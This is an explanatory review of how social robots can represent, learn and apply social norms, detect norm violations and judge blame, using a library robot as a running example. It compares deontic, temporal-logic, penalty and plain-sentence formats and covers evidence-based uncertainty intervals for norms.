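# How robots represent social norms, detect violations efficiently and assign blame

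## What the robot has to do, from stored norm to blame

In robotics, norm competence is a machine's ability to represent the social and moral rules of the people it works among, follow them, and recognise when someone breaks them. Most of these rules are informal. They cover theft and broken promises but also, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes, how loudly to talk and how close to stand. People start learning them early in childhood, but machines do not. Olson (2025), for example, complains in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that his voice assistant does not know that it should not tell him the weather while he is asleep. To respond fairly when someone breaks a rule, a robot also has to work out how far that person is at fault.

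Suppose a robot is reshelving books in a library reading room when a phone rings. In one case, the owner forgot to silence it and digs through her bag until the noise stops. In another, the owner takes the call and talks loudly for several minutes. Both owners have broken a norm of the reading room, but most people would blame the second much more.

### The four tasks

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, propose that robots need a capacity to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. Applying a norm to someone else's conduct means detecting a violation and judging who is to blame. The library robot therefore has to store norms, activate the ones that apply, detect the violation and judge blame, with each task using the result of the previous one.

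To store norms, a robot first needs evidence of what its community requires. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, list four sources: explicit instructions, what people do, how their behaviour burdens them and benefits others, and other people's approval or disapproval. A robot that only watched people would miss many norms, because obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action and nobody is praised for standing in line. If it saw no phone calls during a month in a library reading room, it couldn't tell whether the library forbids calls or nobody happened to make one. Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore recommend that designers supply a starting set of norms, which the robot then updates from instruction and experience. Later steps receive the stored norms as records, each of which links an action to a context and marks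 the action as required, forbidden or allowed.

Activation takes the stored norms and a description of the present situation, and returns a norm bundle, the set of norms that one context activates together. People recognise a context from cues such as the physical space, the time of day, people's roles and relationships, and the activity under way, according to *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015). A reading room full of people studying activates the norms of keeping phones silent and not holding phone conversations, but not the norms of the café downstairs, where a ringing phone violates no norm.

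To detect violations, the robot divides the stream of activity in the room into separate events and compares each with the bundle of active norms. A program that makes this comparison is called a norm monitor. The result is an event judgment, a verdict that an event breaks a norm. For the forgetful owner, the monitor reports that a phone rang where phones should be silent. For the talker, it reports the same violation and a second one, a loud conversation.

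To judge blame, the robot combines the event judgment with whatever it can find out about the owner. The result is a blame judgment, which is an assessment of how far this person is at fault. The degree of fault matters for what the robot does next. The owner who forgot, for example, needs a reminder at most. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, warn that a rebuke too harsh or too mild for the violation may make the robot's communication less effective and damage its rapport with people.

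Errors in an early task carry through to the later ones. If the robot mistakes the reading room for the café, it activates the wrong bundle of norms, the monitor detects no violation, and the robot never gets to assigning blame.

### What makes something a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand this of each other. "Action" here includes omissions, mental acts and bringing about an outcome, so an owner can break a norm by leaving her phone on, even though she did nothing at the moment it rang. The definition does not include punishment, which some theorists consider part of what a norm is. Malle, Bello and Scheutz see no reason to call something less of a norm because a community keeps it so reliably that it never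 has to punish anyone.

The second condition separates norms from preferences. Taking milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because nobody insists that others do the same, while getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of each other. Goals don't meet the condition either. A reader may be set on finishing her chapter by noon, and this may guide her morning as firmly as any norm, but nobody else requires it of her. Values such as fairness or dignity apply to many kinds of action in many settings, whereas a norm applies to a particular action in a particular context. Malle and Scheutz arrange norms and values in layers, with concrete rules at the bottom (don't eat with your fingers), principles in the middle (be polite to the elderly) and values such as respect at the top. Each layer puts the one above it into practice. "Silence your phone" would belong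 at the bottom, under a principle such as consideration for other readers.

These distinctions are hard for any machine that learns by observation. On a warm day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest some signs that could help tell the two apart. People queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. Queueing also means giving something up, since everyone would rather order immediately, and bystanders scold those who cut in.

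They distinguish between a norm existing, an agent knowing about it, and the agent complying with it. The norm exists when the community meets both conditions. An agent represents the norm when it knows that the conditions hold, and complies when it tries to follow the instruction because they hold. By this standard, a robot that is quiet in the reading room only because it has no loudspeaker is not complying with the norm.

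Norms come in three types. A prescription requires an action (silence your phone when you come in), a prohibition forbids one (no phone conversations in the reading room), and a permission allows one (calls are fine in the lobby). The robot has to record the type because each type affects its planning differently. In Malle, Bello and Scheutz's scheme, prescriptions create goals, prohibitions stop the pursuit of goals that would lead to a forbidden act or outcome, and permissions affirm goals the robot already has. Logicians usually treat "permitted" as equivalent to "not forbidden", but ordinary people do not. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology, cites survey research in which the choice between the two wordings changed the answers. A robot that asks library visitors about the rules may therefore record a different norm depending on how it phrases the question.

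Some norms are moral and others merely social, but researchers disagree about where the line falls and whether it is sharp. The best-known test comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began his experiments in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel counted a judgment as moral if the participant thought the act would be wrong elsewhere too, and even if the authorities allowed it. People usually justified such judgments by pointing to harm, injustice or rights. He counted a judgment as conventional if the participant thought the act was wrong only locally and only while the rule stood. By their fourth birthday, most children reacted differently to clear cases of each kind, such as hitting another child and chewing gum in class. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a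 much wider range of acts as moral. *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide* (Kimbrough and Thrasher, 2025) reports two studies with 731 participants, in which judgments about supposedly moral matters shifted with the local consensus and even harmful acts became more acceptable when the community approved of them.

The phone rule is a convention by Turiel's test, since the head librarian could suspend it for an evening event, although a loud call also does a little harm to everyone trying to read. The two-condition definition covers both moral norms and conventions, so a robot can use it without settling the dispute. The robot would still need to know which norms someone in charge can waive.

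### Judging the event and judging the person

To make an event judgment, the robot needs a norm, a context in which the norm applies, and an event that conflicts with it. For example, it can judge that a ringtone in the reading room violates a norm without knowing whose phone it is. Blame is directed at a person, so to assign it the robot also has to find the phone's owner and learn a good deal about her. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents the path model, which most of this work relies on. The model is an ordered series of questions about cause, intention, reasons and prevention.

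Malle and Scheutz illustrate the difference with this sentence: Sharon took a t-shirt out of the store without paying. About 75 percent of people take this to be intentional. If the story adds that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears. If it adds instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, the act looks unintentional. In every version, a monitor would report that an unpaid-for shirt had left the store, but the blame would differ.

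In his 2021 review, Malle sorts moral judgments into four classes by the information they use. Evaluations, such as "that's bad", need only the behaviour and its outcome. A robot's event judgment is closest to an evaluation, except that the norm is explicit. Norm judgments concern what people may or must do, and are typically made before anyone has acted. Wrongness judgments concern intentional acts, so they also take account of the agent's mental states. Blame depends on the outcome, causation, intentionality, mental states and preventability, and it also applies to accidents.

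The forgotten phone shows why a robot needs that last extension. It would be odd to call forgetting to silence a phone "morally wrong". In a random sample of 100 uses of that phrase from a large corpus of American English, Malle found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. Blame applies to both phone owners, but on different grounds. For the talker, it depends on her reasons, and a doctor guiding someone through an emergency has a good one. The forgetful owner had no reason for letting the phone ring, so blame depends on whether she could and should have prevented it. A large sign at the door makes it harder to deny that she could and should have.

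Malle's review also estimates that an evaluation takes 300 to 600 milliseconds and blame takes roughly 1,600. These speeds support treating the event judgment as the lighter task less strongly than they seem to, because the lower figure comes from the brain's earliest electrical responses and the higher one from conscious judgments. People also need about 1,600 milliseconds to consciously judge that something is bad.

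Experiments on distracted people provide better evidence. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which participants judged harmful acts while doing a second task. They could still tell accidents from intentional harm, but they judged the accidents more harshly than undistracted people did. Recognising that an act was an accident seems to take less effort than judging it more leniently for that reason. Children show a similar pattern, and around the age of three they often blame accidental and intentional harm equally. Kupfer and colleagues offer another explanation for this, that young children understand intentions well enough but think people ought to take care, and so treat an accident as negligence. That explanation fits the distracted adults less well, because it does not explain why a second task should make anyone stricter about carelessness.

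Malle and Scheutz point out that a robot can detect norm violations without being able to assign blame. They suggest that people might trust such a robot as a security monitor or crime detector. In the library, it could log every ringtone accurately, but it would have no grounds for treating the woman digging through her bag differently from someone who had left her phone on deliberately.

### Where the approach comes from

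Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, built the framework that these tasks belong to. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) divided moral competence into four components: a system of norms with the language to talk about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. Their 2015 paper made moral vocabulary a separate, fifth element. Their later restatement, *Learning How to Behave*, kept the five and grouped them into two constituents, norms and vocabulary, and three activities that build on them. Storing and activating norms fall under the norm system, while detecting violations and judging blame fall under moral cognition. The framework lists what ordinary people expect of one another, not what "true" moral competence is. Under the framework, a robot can have some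 of the elements and lack others.

The first software governed only the robot's own conduct. Scheutz and Malle's *Think and Do the Right Thing* describes a change to DIARC, their control architecture for robots. Each script of actions now included a set of impermissible actions, and the program checked every step against that set before carrying it out. If a step was in the set, the program searched for a permissible alternative. If it found none, it called a moral reasoning component, where one was present, to determine whether to override the ban. According to an interview published by Brown University (2014), the project was only beginning to formalise its theory of blame so that a computer could use it.

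Computer scientists have a separate tradition of research on norms in multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs that act independently but must coordinate with each other. This tradition includes much of the work on norm monitors. Malle, Bello and Scheutz acknowledge that it covers some of the same requirements they discuss, but typically from a more behavioural and collective point of view. For example, one method they cite identifies norms in a simulated society from the sanctions its members impose on each other. They focus instead on what an individual agent needs internally for a norm to guide it.

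Malle, Bello and Scheutz argue that a machine that learns only to match human behaviour, or to avoid human sanctions, cannot express what it has learned. It may go quiet in the reading room but be unable to tell a visitor which norm she has broken, or to recognise that two norms conflict. It needs an explicit representation of each norm to do these things.

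## Writing a norm in a form a robot can use

An explicit norm needs a notation, and the choice of notation affects what the robot can later do with the norm. Designers have at least five ways to write the rule that people must be quiet in the library:

- a conditional: InLibrary → O(quiet)
- a two-place operator: O(quiet, InLibrary)
- a temporal-logic formula: G(InLibrary → quiet)
- a penalty: lose 50 points for every moment of noise in the library
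- a plain sentence for a language model: "Be quiet in the library."

### One norm in five formats

O is a deontic operator, a symbol that marks an action as required, forbidden or allowed. Here it marks being quiet as required. Malle, Bello and Scheutz give the general patterns as C → D(A) and D(A, C), where A is the action, C the context and D any deontic operator. The first is a conditional and reads "if you are in the library, then you must be quiet". The second uses a two-place operator to tie the action directly to the context, as in "being quiet is required, given the library". The two forms lead to different conclusions when a robot reasons with them, even though they look interchangeable.

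In either pattern, recognizing the context C takes a good deal of perception. Malle, Bello and Scheutz doubt that C could be a long list of conditions that must all hold, because a library with no shelves in view is still a library. They find it more plausible that the robot adds up the evidence and checks whether "library" is more likely than any other context.

Temporal logic adds operators for time. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some later moment" and X means "at the next moment". The formula G(InLibrary → quiet) is true of a stretch of behaviour if the robot is quiet at every moment it spends in the library. The formula contains no deontic operator, so it only describes compliance, and the robot's planner has to treat it as a goal. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes earlier software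 from Scheutz's group that worked this way. Each formula had a weight, and when the program could not satisfy all the formulas, it minimised the total weight of those it broke.

A norm can be written as a penalty in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. Scheutz and Little trained a simulated supermarket shopper this way. It lost 1 point per time step and 50 for each norm violation, and it gained 1,000 for reaching the shopping baskets. With such numbers, a robot can gain points by breaking a norm. A library robot that saved 60 time steps by making noise during one of them would finish 10 points ahead. A much larger penalty would prevent this, but it would also keep the robot silent when a reader collapses and needs help, unless the designer had assigned points for calling for help.

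A norm is easiest to write as a plain sentence. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, receives the sentence with a description of the scene and works out what to do. The designer doesn't have to define what counts as quiet, but also can't see how the model interprets the word. Olson's program instead parses a sentence such as "You should not eat in the library" into a frame with places for the operator, the behaviour and the context, and later reasoning uses the frame. He tried the parser on 105 sentences. Everyday wording is often vague about the operator. "You don't have to cook" may mean that cooking is optional, or it may be a polite way of telling someone to keep out of the kitchen. Olson's notation can record only what is certain, that cooking isn't required.

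### Where "if-then" goes wrong

In ordinary logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So while the robot is outside the library, both InLibrary → O(quiet) and InLibrary → O(shout) are true. If the robot stored norms simply as true conditionals, it would have no grounds for rejecting the second until it entered the library.

Worse trouble starts once someone has broken a norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz refer to a 1963 article by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm on duties that arise when a person fails in another duty. His puzzle is easy to move to the library. Suppose the staff hand out green stickers for silenced phones, and the rules are as follows:

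- Readers must silence their phones: O(silence).
- It must be the case that a reader who silences her phone puts a sticker on it: O(silence → sticker).
- A reader who doesn't silence her phone must not put a sticker on it: not silence → O(no sticker).

A reader then comes in and leaves her phone on. In standard deontic logic, anything that follows from required things is also required, so the first two rules together require her to put on a sticker. The last rule forbids it because her phone is on. The robot concludes that she both must and must not use the sticker, although the rules are sensible. Rewriting the sticker rule as silence → O(sticker) removes the contradiction, but then both this rule and silence → O(no sticker) are true merely because she left her phone on.

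With the two-place operator, the rules become O(silence, always), O(sticker, silence) and O(no sticker, not silence). None of them becomes true just because its context is absent. But the operator solves the problem only when combined with a suitable rule for detachment, the step that turns a norm with a context into a plain duty. Olson adopts factual detachment, under which a norm takes effect when its context is a fact. The phone is on, so the reader must not use a sticker, and she still ought to silence the phone. Both conclusions are correct and compatible. Under the rival rule, deontic detachment, a norm takes effect when its context is itself required. Silencing is required, so the robot would tell her to put a green sticker on a phone that can still ring.

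Olson defends his choice partly with psychology. In one experiment he cites, a picture of a library brought the norm of silence to mind in people who expected to visit one. This result fits factual detachment, but it provides little evidence about the sticker case, where people have to reason about a duty someone has already failed to meet.

The two-place operator does not handle exceptions either. Under Olson's definitions, a norm that is active in the library is also active in every narrower version of that context, such as his example of being in the library while wearing clothes. O(quiet, InLibrary) therefore still holds when the library is on fire.

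### Exceptions and changes of mind

To allow for exceptions, Olson uses default logic, in which rules apply unless information in the program blocks them. A standard example is the rule that birds can fly, which applies as long as nothing suggests that the bird is a penguin. He combines this with the way norms carry over between general and specific actions. A prohibition on a general action also covers its specific forms, so if talking is forbidden then shouting is forbidden too. Requirements carry over from the specific action to the general one, so someone who must cook vegetables must cook, but someone who must cook is free to make something else.

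In Olson's calculus, each of these inferences holds unless the same speaker later says something inconsistent with it. If a librarian tells the robot "No talking in the reading room" and later adds "You may whisper", the robot stops inferring that whispering is forbidden but still infers that shouting and phone calls are. The original rule stays in memory as the librarian gave it. Olson contrasts this with programs that rewrite stored norms after every conflict, which becomes computationally demanding and hard to track as the edits accumulate.

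Those programs often follow legal maxims, such as preferring the more specific rule or the more recent one. Olson's proofs suggest that only recency settles real conflicts. When the more specific rule seems to win, the rules don't actually conflict. For example, "You must cook on Monday" and "Helping to cook in the morning is optional" are compatible, because a person can cook on Monday without helping anyone else cook.

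Relying on recency gives an odd result when the librarian speaks in the opposite order. If she allows whispering in the morning and says "No talking" to a noisy group in the afternoon, the calculus implies that she has now banned whispering too, which she probably didn't intend. The approach works better for someone who has changed her mind than for someone who repeats a general rule and assumes the exceptions still apply.

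The calculus also works out only what one speaker believes, whereas a norm depends on a whole community. Olson's separate theory for combining many people's testimony deals with how certain a norm is, but he says he does not yet know how to join it to the calculus.

### Giving a norm its meaning in a particular place

The robot still needs a definition of "quiet". For a visitor it means keeping her voice down, while for a cleaning robot it may mean switching off a motor. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) therefore separates the abstract norm from its meaning in a given place.

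They call the abstract part an institution. It consists of roles, actions, artifacts (the relevant objects) and norms that connect them, and it doesn't refer to any particular person, robot or object. A norm applies a word such as "must", "must not" or "before" to a combination of role, action and object. In their trading institution, for example, a buyer must pay with some form of payment, and must pay before receiving the goods.

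A separate description, called the domain, lists the agents and objects present, what each agent can do with which object, and state variables such as an object's position. A grounding then connects the institution to the domain. In Tomic and colleagues' example, children decide to play football in a meadow. Two trees count as goalposts, the meadow as the pitch, and Tom as the goalkeeper. If robots play instead, the institution stays the same and only the domain and the grounding change.

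A trajectory is a record of the state variables' values over time, and the precise meaning of a norm is the set of all trajectories that respect it. For silence, Tomic and colleagues suggest that the volume of a behaviour has to be low or off. A cleaning robot in the library would need a variable for its motor noise, and the norm would allow only trajectories in which that variable stays low. To verify behaviour, the program checks whether the observed trajectory belongs to the set for every norm.

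In one worked example, a robot gives cash to a person named Sally and gets a battery in return. This trajectory passes. In a second version Sally hands the cash back, and the trajectory fails because the grounding lists the battery, not cash, as the goods. The if-then problem also recurs here in a milder form. The formula for "pay before you receive the goods" requires only that paying come first if both happen, so a buyer who takes the battery and never pays satisfies it. The program detects the missing payment only because the institution contains a separate norm that the buyer must pay.

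Tomic and colleagues also ran a chasing game with real robots. A runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher follows. To replace the robot runner with a child, they only had to change who was assigned the role. This shows that the separation works for a game with a few simple rules, but somebody still has to define each norm word in terms of the available state variables. The framework also handles only one institution at a time. Tomic and colleagues leave for later work games played inside a school, where the school's norms still apply.

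### Learning norms from demonstrations

Olson's robot learns norms from what people tell it, and Tomic and colleagues write theirs by hand. Scheutz and Little's program instead extracts explicit norms by watching others perform a task. It records norms as O(a, s, t) or P(a, s, t), which mean that action a is required or permitted, respectively, in state s during task t. If every demonstrator does the same thing in a given state, the program records that action as required. If it observes two different actions in that state, it records both as permitted. It treats any action it has never observed as forbidden, unless it receives an instruction or evidence to the contrary.

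They tested this in a simulated supermarket with 437 positions, where the task was to find the shopping baskets. Of the 349 positions that mattered, the program recorded a single required action for 278, or 80 percent, so it had to learn by trial and error only where it had a choice. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed around 1,500 rounds to become reliable.

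The head start is smaller than it looks, because the comparison doesn't count the training behind the demonstrations. They came from a reinforcement learner that had trained for 2,500 rounds with a penalty for each violation. The comparison would be fairer if people who already know how to shop gave the demonstrations.

A more basic problem is that most of these records are not norms. For example, nobody requires a shopper on a particular floor tile to turn left. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the program records as required may just be the best one available. This does little harm in a robot designed to act safely, since it can avoid trouble by copying well-behaved people. It does more harm in a robot that judges others, which would count a shopper's unusual route to the baskets as a violation.

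A second procedure looks for more general norms by comparing complete shopping trips, finding the locations they share, and recording which facts changed between one location and the next. From two trips, it generated candidate norms requiring a shopper to hold a basket, put something in it, pay, and reach the exit at some point. In temporal notation, the first of these is F O has(agent, basket). Nested formulas can also require paying to come after getting the basket. To distinguish a real norm, such as paying, from something that is just part of shopping, such as putting an item in the basket, the program would need the kind of evidence that Malle, Bello and Scheutz recommend, such as a bystander's disapproval.

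The results count against learning norms through penalties alone. At the start of training on a full shopping trip, the ordinary reinforcement learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single round. Scheutz and Little also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. It took about 50 hours on the basket task and recovered a reward for reaching the basket and a small penalty for each step, but nothing about norms.

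Their own method has trouble when actions can fail. A robot that ends up in a state no demonstrator visited would treat that state as forbidden but have no guidance on how to leave it. The detailed records are also tied to one floor plan, so they would not carry over to another shop.

### How norms fit together

A robot will store many norms, and if they were in a plain list, it would have to search through all of them. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil propose four properties of the human norm system, one of which is structured representations. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that the structure is a network. Each node is an instruction to act, and the link between two nodes is the probability that the same context activates both. "Speak softly" would have a strong link to "silence your phone" and hardly any link to "wear a helmet".

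They expect such networks to have a core of widely shared or important norms and a periphery of weaker ones. They also expect tight clusters, one for each kind of context, with a few norms connecting them. They have some preliminary findings that fit these expectations. When people looked at a photograph of a library and listed what one should do there, their answers formed a cluster, and the norms they mentioned early were also mentioned by more people. Across everyday scenes, 95 percent of the norms people named belonged to only one scene.

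This is weak evidence for a claim about how memory is organised. A norm may come to mind first because signs and librarians repeat it, regardless of its place in a network. The expectation about connections between clusters comes largely from research on word meanings, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz think norm networks will differ from networks of word meanings. They call the idea of a core and periphery a plausible hypothesis and note that researchers know little about how people organise norms.

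Malle and Scheutz's levels of rules, principles and values would add a second kind of structure. Suppose a pilot learns he has a serious heart condition and flies a full passenger plane without telling anyone. At the lowest level, he breaks a rule that pilots must report such conditions. The principle above it is that nobody should expose others to a serious danger they don't know about, and the value above that is human life.

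A robot that knew only the concrete rule could detect this violation, but it would miss a pilot who flies after taking a medicine that makes him drowsy if no rule mentioned that medicine. The principle covers both pilots and explains why the rule exists, but it is much harder to apply. A program can easily check whether a pilot filed a report. To apply the principle, it would have to judge how much risk is too much, since every flight carries some. The principle may also conflict with others, such as the principle that medical information is normally private.

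Olson's links between general and specific actions are a start, because they let a program conclude that a ban on yelling covers yelling loudly. They don't connect actions to values, such as reporting a heart condition to "human life", because a value isn't a kind of action. The levels remain a hypothesis about people, and the upper ones have no agreed notation for robots.

### Comparing the formats

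| Format | Inspection | Time limits | Exceptions | Learning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, C → D(A) | Easy to read | Needs extra symbols | Poor, and contradictions can follow a violation | Mostly from instruction | Low for a simple lookup |
| Two-place operator, D(A, C) | Easy to read | Needs extra symbols | Good once default rules are added | From sentences (Olson) | Low for a lookup, higher with default rules |
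| Temporal formula | Readable with training | Best of the five | The designer writes them in or adds weights | From demonstrations | High in large environments |
| Penalty | The number is visible but the norm is not | Needs a record of the past | Other rewards can outweigh the norm | By trial and error, with violations, or from behaviour | Slow to train, cheap to run |
| Plain sentence | The rule is readable but its use is not | Easy to state, hard to guarantee | Easy to state, hard to guarantee | By telling the robot | A run of the model for each decision |

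Norms in logical formats are easier to inspect. Olson distinguishes a program that can give a readable justification from one whose actual steps people can examine. A language model can fluently justify asking a visitor to lower her voice, but its justification does not show that the sentence about the library caused the request. If the norm is written as O(quiet, InLibrary), a technician can look it up and follow each inference from it.

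Time limits are awkward to write even in temporal logic. F(silent) requires a ringing phone to fall silent eventually, so a phone that rings all afternoon may still satisfy it. To allow two time steps, the designer has to write that the phone is silent at the next step or the one after, and a limit of several minutes needs a very long formula or a logic with clocks. A penalty that depends only on the present moment is the same for a phone that has just started ringing and one that has rung for five minutes. Scheutz and Little point to reward machines, which keep track of some of what has happened so far, as a partial remedy.

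The penalty seems most attractive when a robot learns norms, since nobody has to write a formula. However, Malle, Bello and Scheutz object to letting a robot find out by experiment which actions offend people. Learning the penalty points from human behaviour avoids these experiments but can make it unclear whom a norm applies to. In their example, a program watches a classroom and infers that the teacher is breaking the norms because the teacher does not behave like the students.

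The more expressive formats require more computation. Scheutz and Little report that the earlier methods with weighted temporal formulas had formal guarantees but were feasible only in small environments. Checking such formulas in a busy room is also a problem for the norm monitor.

A designer can also combine formats, as Scheutz's group did when it put weights on temporal formulas. The library robot could sensibly take the rule from the librarian as a sentence and store it as O(quiet, InLibrary), so that she can check what the robot understood. It would need a temporal formula only where timing matters, as in a rule that a phone must stop ringing within a minute. Each translation could still introduce errors. If the parser reads "you don't have to whisper" as a ban on whispering, the robot will treat every whispering reader as a violator.

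## Recording how strong and how certain a norm is

The record O(quiet, InLibrary) doesn't show how much library visitors mind noise, how many of them are actually quiet, or how good the robot's evidence for the norm is. The robot needs this information to choose between norms or respond to someone who breaks one.

### Demand, prevalence and certainty

Normative demand is how strongly a community insists on a norm, and prevalence is the share of the community that follows it. Both are facts about the community, while certainty is how strongly the robot's evidence supports the claim that the norm exists.

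Demand and prevalence usually rise together, since people tend to do what others insist on. As a first approximation, Malle, Bello and Scheutz treat demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how serious the consequences of a violation are. They also point out that the two can diverge. People may keep insisting on a dying norm even as fewer of them follow it. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that nobody insists on strongly, if following it benefits them. For example, most people keep to one side of a busy staircase because it is quicker, though few would scold someone who didn't.

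A robot's certainty that a norm exists can differ from how strongly the norm demands compliance and from how many people obey it. After reading a sign at the door, a robot may be almost certain that the library forbids phone calls but not know how many visitors obey. If the robot confused certainty with demand, it might rebuke someone harshly for breaking a trivial rule, just because it was sure the rule existed.

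### From "frowned upon" to "forbidden"

People often show how strongly they demand something by the words they choose. Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, tested whether English speakers agree on how to order such words by strength or treat them as rough synonyms. In the first of four studies, participants ranked 23 terms by how strongly they express prohibition or prescription. New participants then rated a similar set of terms on a scale from 1 to 10, and their average ratings matched the earlier average ranks almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98. Words that Malle placed in two different lists received nearly the same rating in both, so the surrounding words made little difference.

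The third study asked people to imagine joining a new community and learning its norms. In the last, 190 people both ranked and rated eight terms on a scale from 1 to 11. Malle kept the terms that were clearly distinct by both methods:

| Prohibition | Mean rating | Prescription | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| frowned upon | 4.25 | suggested | 5.36 |
| objectionable | 5.89 | encouraged | 6.31 |
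| unacceptable | 7.31 | called for | 7.31 |
| barred | 9.47 | expected | 8.87 |
| forbidden | 10.58 | required | 10.30 |

The mean for "frowned upon" is probably a misprint for 4.51, because 4.25 is not at the centre of its published confidence interval.

Participants read in the instructions that the words differed in strength, which may have encouraged them to invent an order. Malle replies that people inventing an order would not have agreed with each other. In the last study, the average correlation between individuals' answers and the group's was between 0.74 and 0.83. He also found four or five levels of strength with several different sets of words, which suggests that the levels don't just reflect the particular words tested.

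The meaning of the numbers is less clear. Malle doesn't know whether the steps between terms are equal, or whether "unacceptable" is equally strong for a rude remark and an injury. Different people rated the prohibitions and the prescriptions, so the two scores of 7.31 do not show that "unacceptable" and "called for" are equally strong. A robot could safely use the scale to rank norms by strength. If a librarian tells it that eating is frowned upon and that phone calls are forbidden, it should record a higher demand for the rule about calls.

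### Belief and plausibility

Certainty needs a different kind of number from strength, and a single probability is a poor measure of it. A probability of 0.5 could mean that the robot has no evidence about a norm, or that it has plenty of evidence, split evenly for and against. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, distinguishes these cases by using two numbers.

The robot considers two possibilities, "the norm holds" and "the norm does not hold". It divides a total mass of 1 between them according to its evidence, and can leave some of the mass undecided. Belief in the norm is the mass on "the norm holds". Plausibility is 1 minus the mass on "the norm does not hold", so it also includes the undecided mass. The two numbers form the uncertainty interval, [belief, plausibility].

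*Towards a computational model of social norms* (2018) gives the example of a seller on the Spanish Steps in Rome who offers someone a flower as a gift. The offer is weak evidence that the flower is a gift, so the model assigns a mass of 0.3 to "gift" and 0 to "not a gift", and leaves 0.7 undecided. The interval for "gift" is therefore [0.3, 1]. If the seller then asks for money, all the mass moves to "not a gift" and the interval becomes [0, 0].

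With no evidence at all, the interval is [0, 1]. With a great deal of evenly divided evidence, it is close to [0.5, 0.5].

### Five library norms with intervals

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach an uncertainty interval to the deontic operator. They illustrate this with five norms for a library, which read as follows in words:

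- **O [0.9, 1] quiet.** Being quiet is required. The evidence supports this to degree 0.9, and none of it points the other way.
- **P [0.8, 0.95] reading.** Reading is permitted. The support is 0.8, with 0.05 against and 0.15 undecided.
- **F [0.9, 1] yelling.** Yelling is forbidden. The support is 0.9, with nothing against.
- **O [0, 0.3] talking.** Talking is required. Nothing supports this and 0.7 counts against it, so the robot is fairly sure that nobody has to talk.
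- **F [0.3, 0.6] talking.** Talking is forbidden. The support is 0.3, with 0.4 against and 0.3 undecided.

The last two intervals are both 0.3 wide, although Sarathy and colleagues describe the last as wider and take its width as a sign of little evidence. The robot has as much evidence about whether talking is forbidden as about whether it is required, but its evidence about a ban is mixed.

None of these numbers measures how strongly people demand that a norm be followed. The robot could be equally certain of a rule against leaving bags on chairs, with an interval of [0.9, 1], even if people only mildly disapprove of breaking it.

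### Updating an interval

When the robot makes an observation, it takes a weighted average of its old interval and the interval that the observation supports:

- new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the observation
- new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Suppose the old interval has a weight of 0.9 and the observation 0.1, and that each observation gives full support to what it shows. An observation in favour of the norm then contributes [1, 1], and one against it contributes [0, 0]. Starting with no evidence, the robot makes two observations for the norm and one against:

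| Observation | Belief | Plausibility | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| For | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | [0.1, 1] |
| For | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | [0.19, 1] |
| Against | 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | [0.171, 0.9] |

Each observation narrows the interval by 10 percent, whatever the observation shows. After 22 observations the interval is less than 0.1 wide, even if the observations contradict each other. Its width therefore reflects how much evidence the robot has, and its position reflects what that evidence favours.

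Recent observations also count for more. If the observation against the norm had come first, the result would have been [0.19, 0.919]. This weighting helps a robot keep up when norms change, but it also makes it easy to sway. A single contrary observation lowers a plausibility of 1 to 0.9, no matter how many earlier observations supported the norm. A designer can reduce this effect by making p₂ smaller, but the robot will then learn more slowly.

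The full algorithm takes in several norms at once. Each source, which may be a visitor, a member of staff or a sign, endorses a norm, rejects it or takes no position on it. The designer can give reliable sources more weight. The program treats every combination of true and false norms as a separate hypothesis, so it can represent connections between norms, such as a ban on talking and a ban on yelling. However, 14 possible actions already produce 16,384 combinations.

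### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's judgments, based on pictures, of which actions were permitted in a library and a boardroom. They simulated two agents that learned permissions as they walked from the library into the boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway, so it counted what it observed there towards both rooms.

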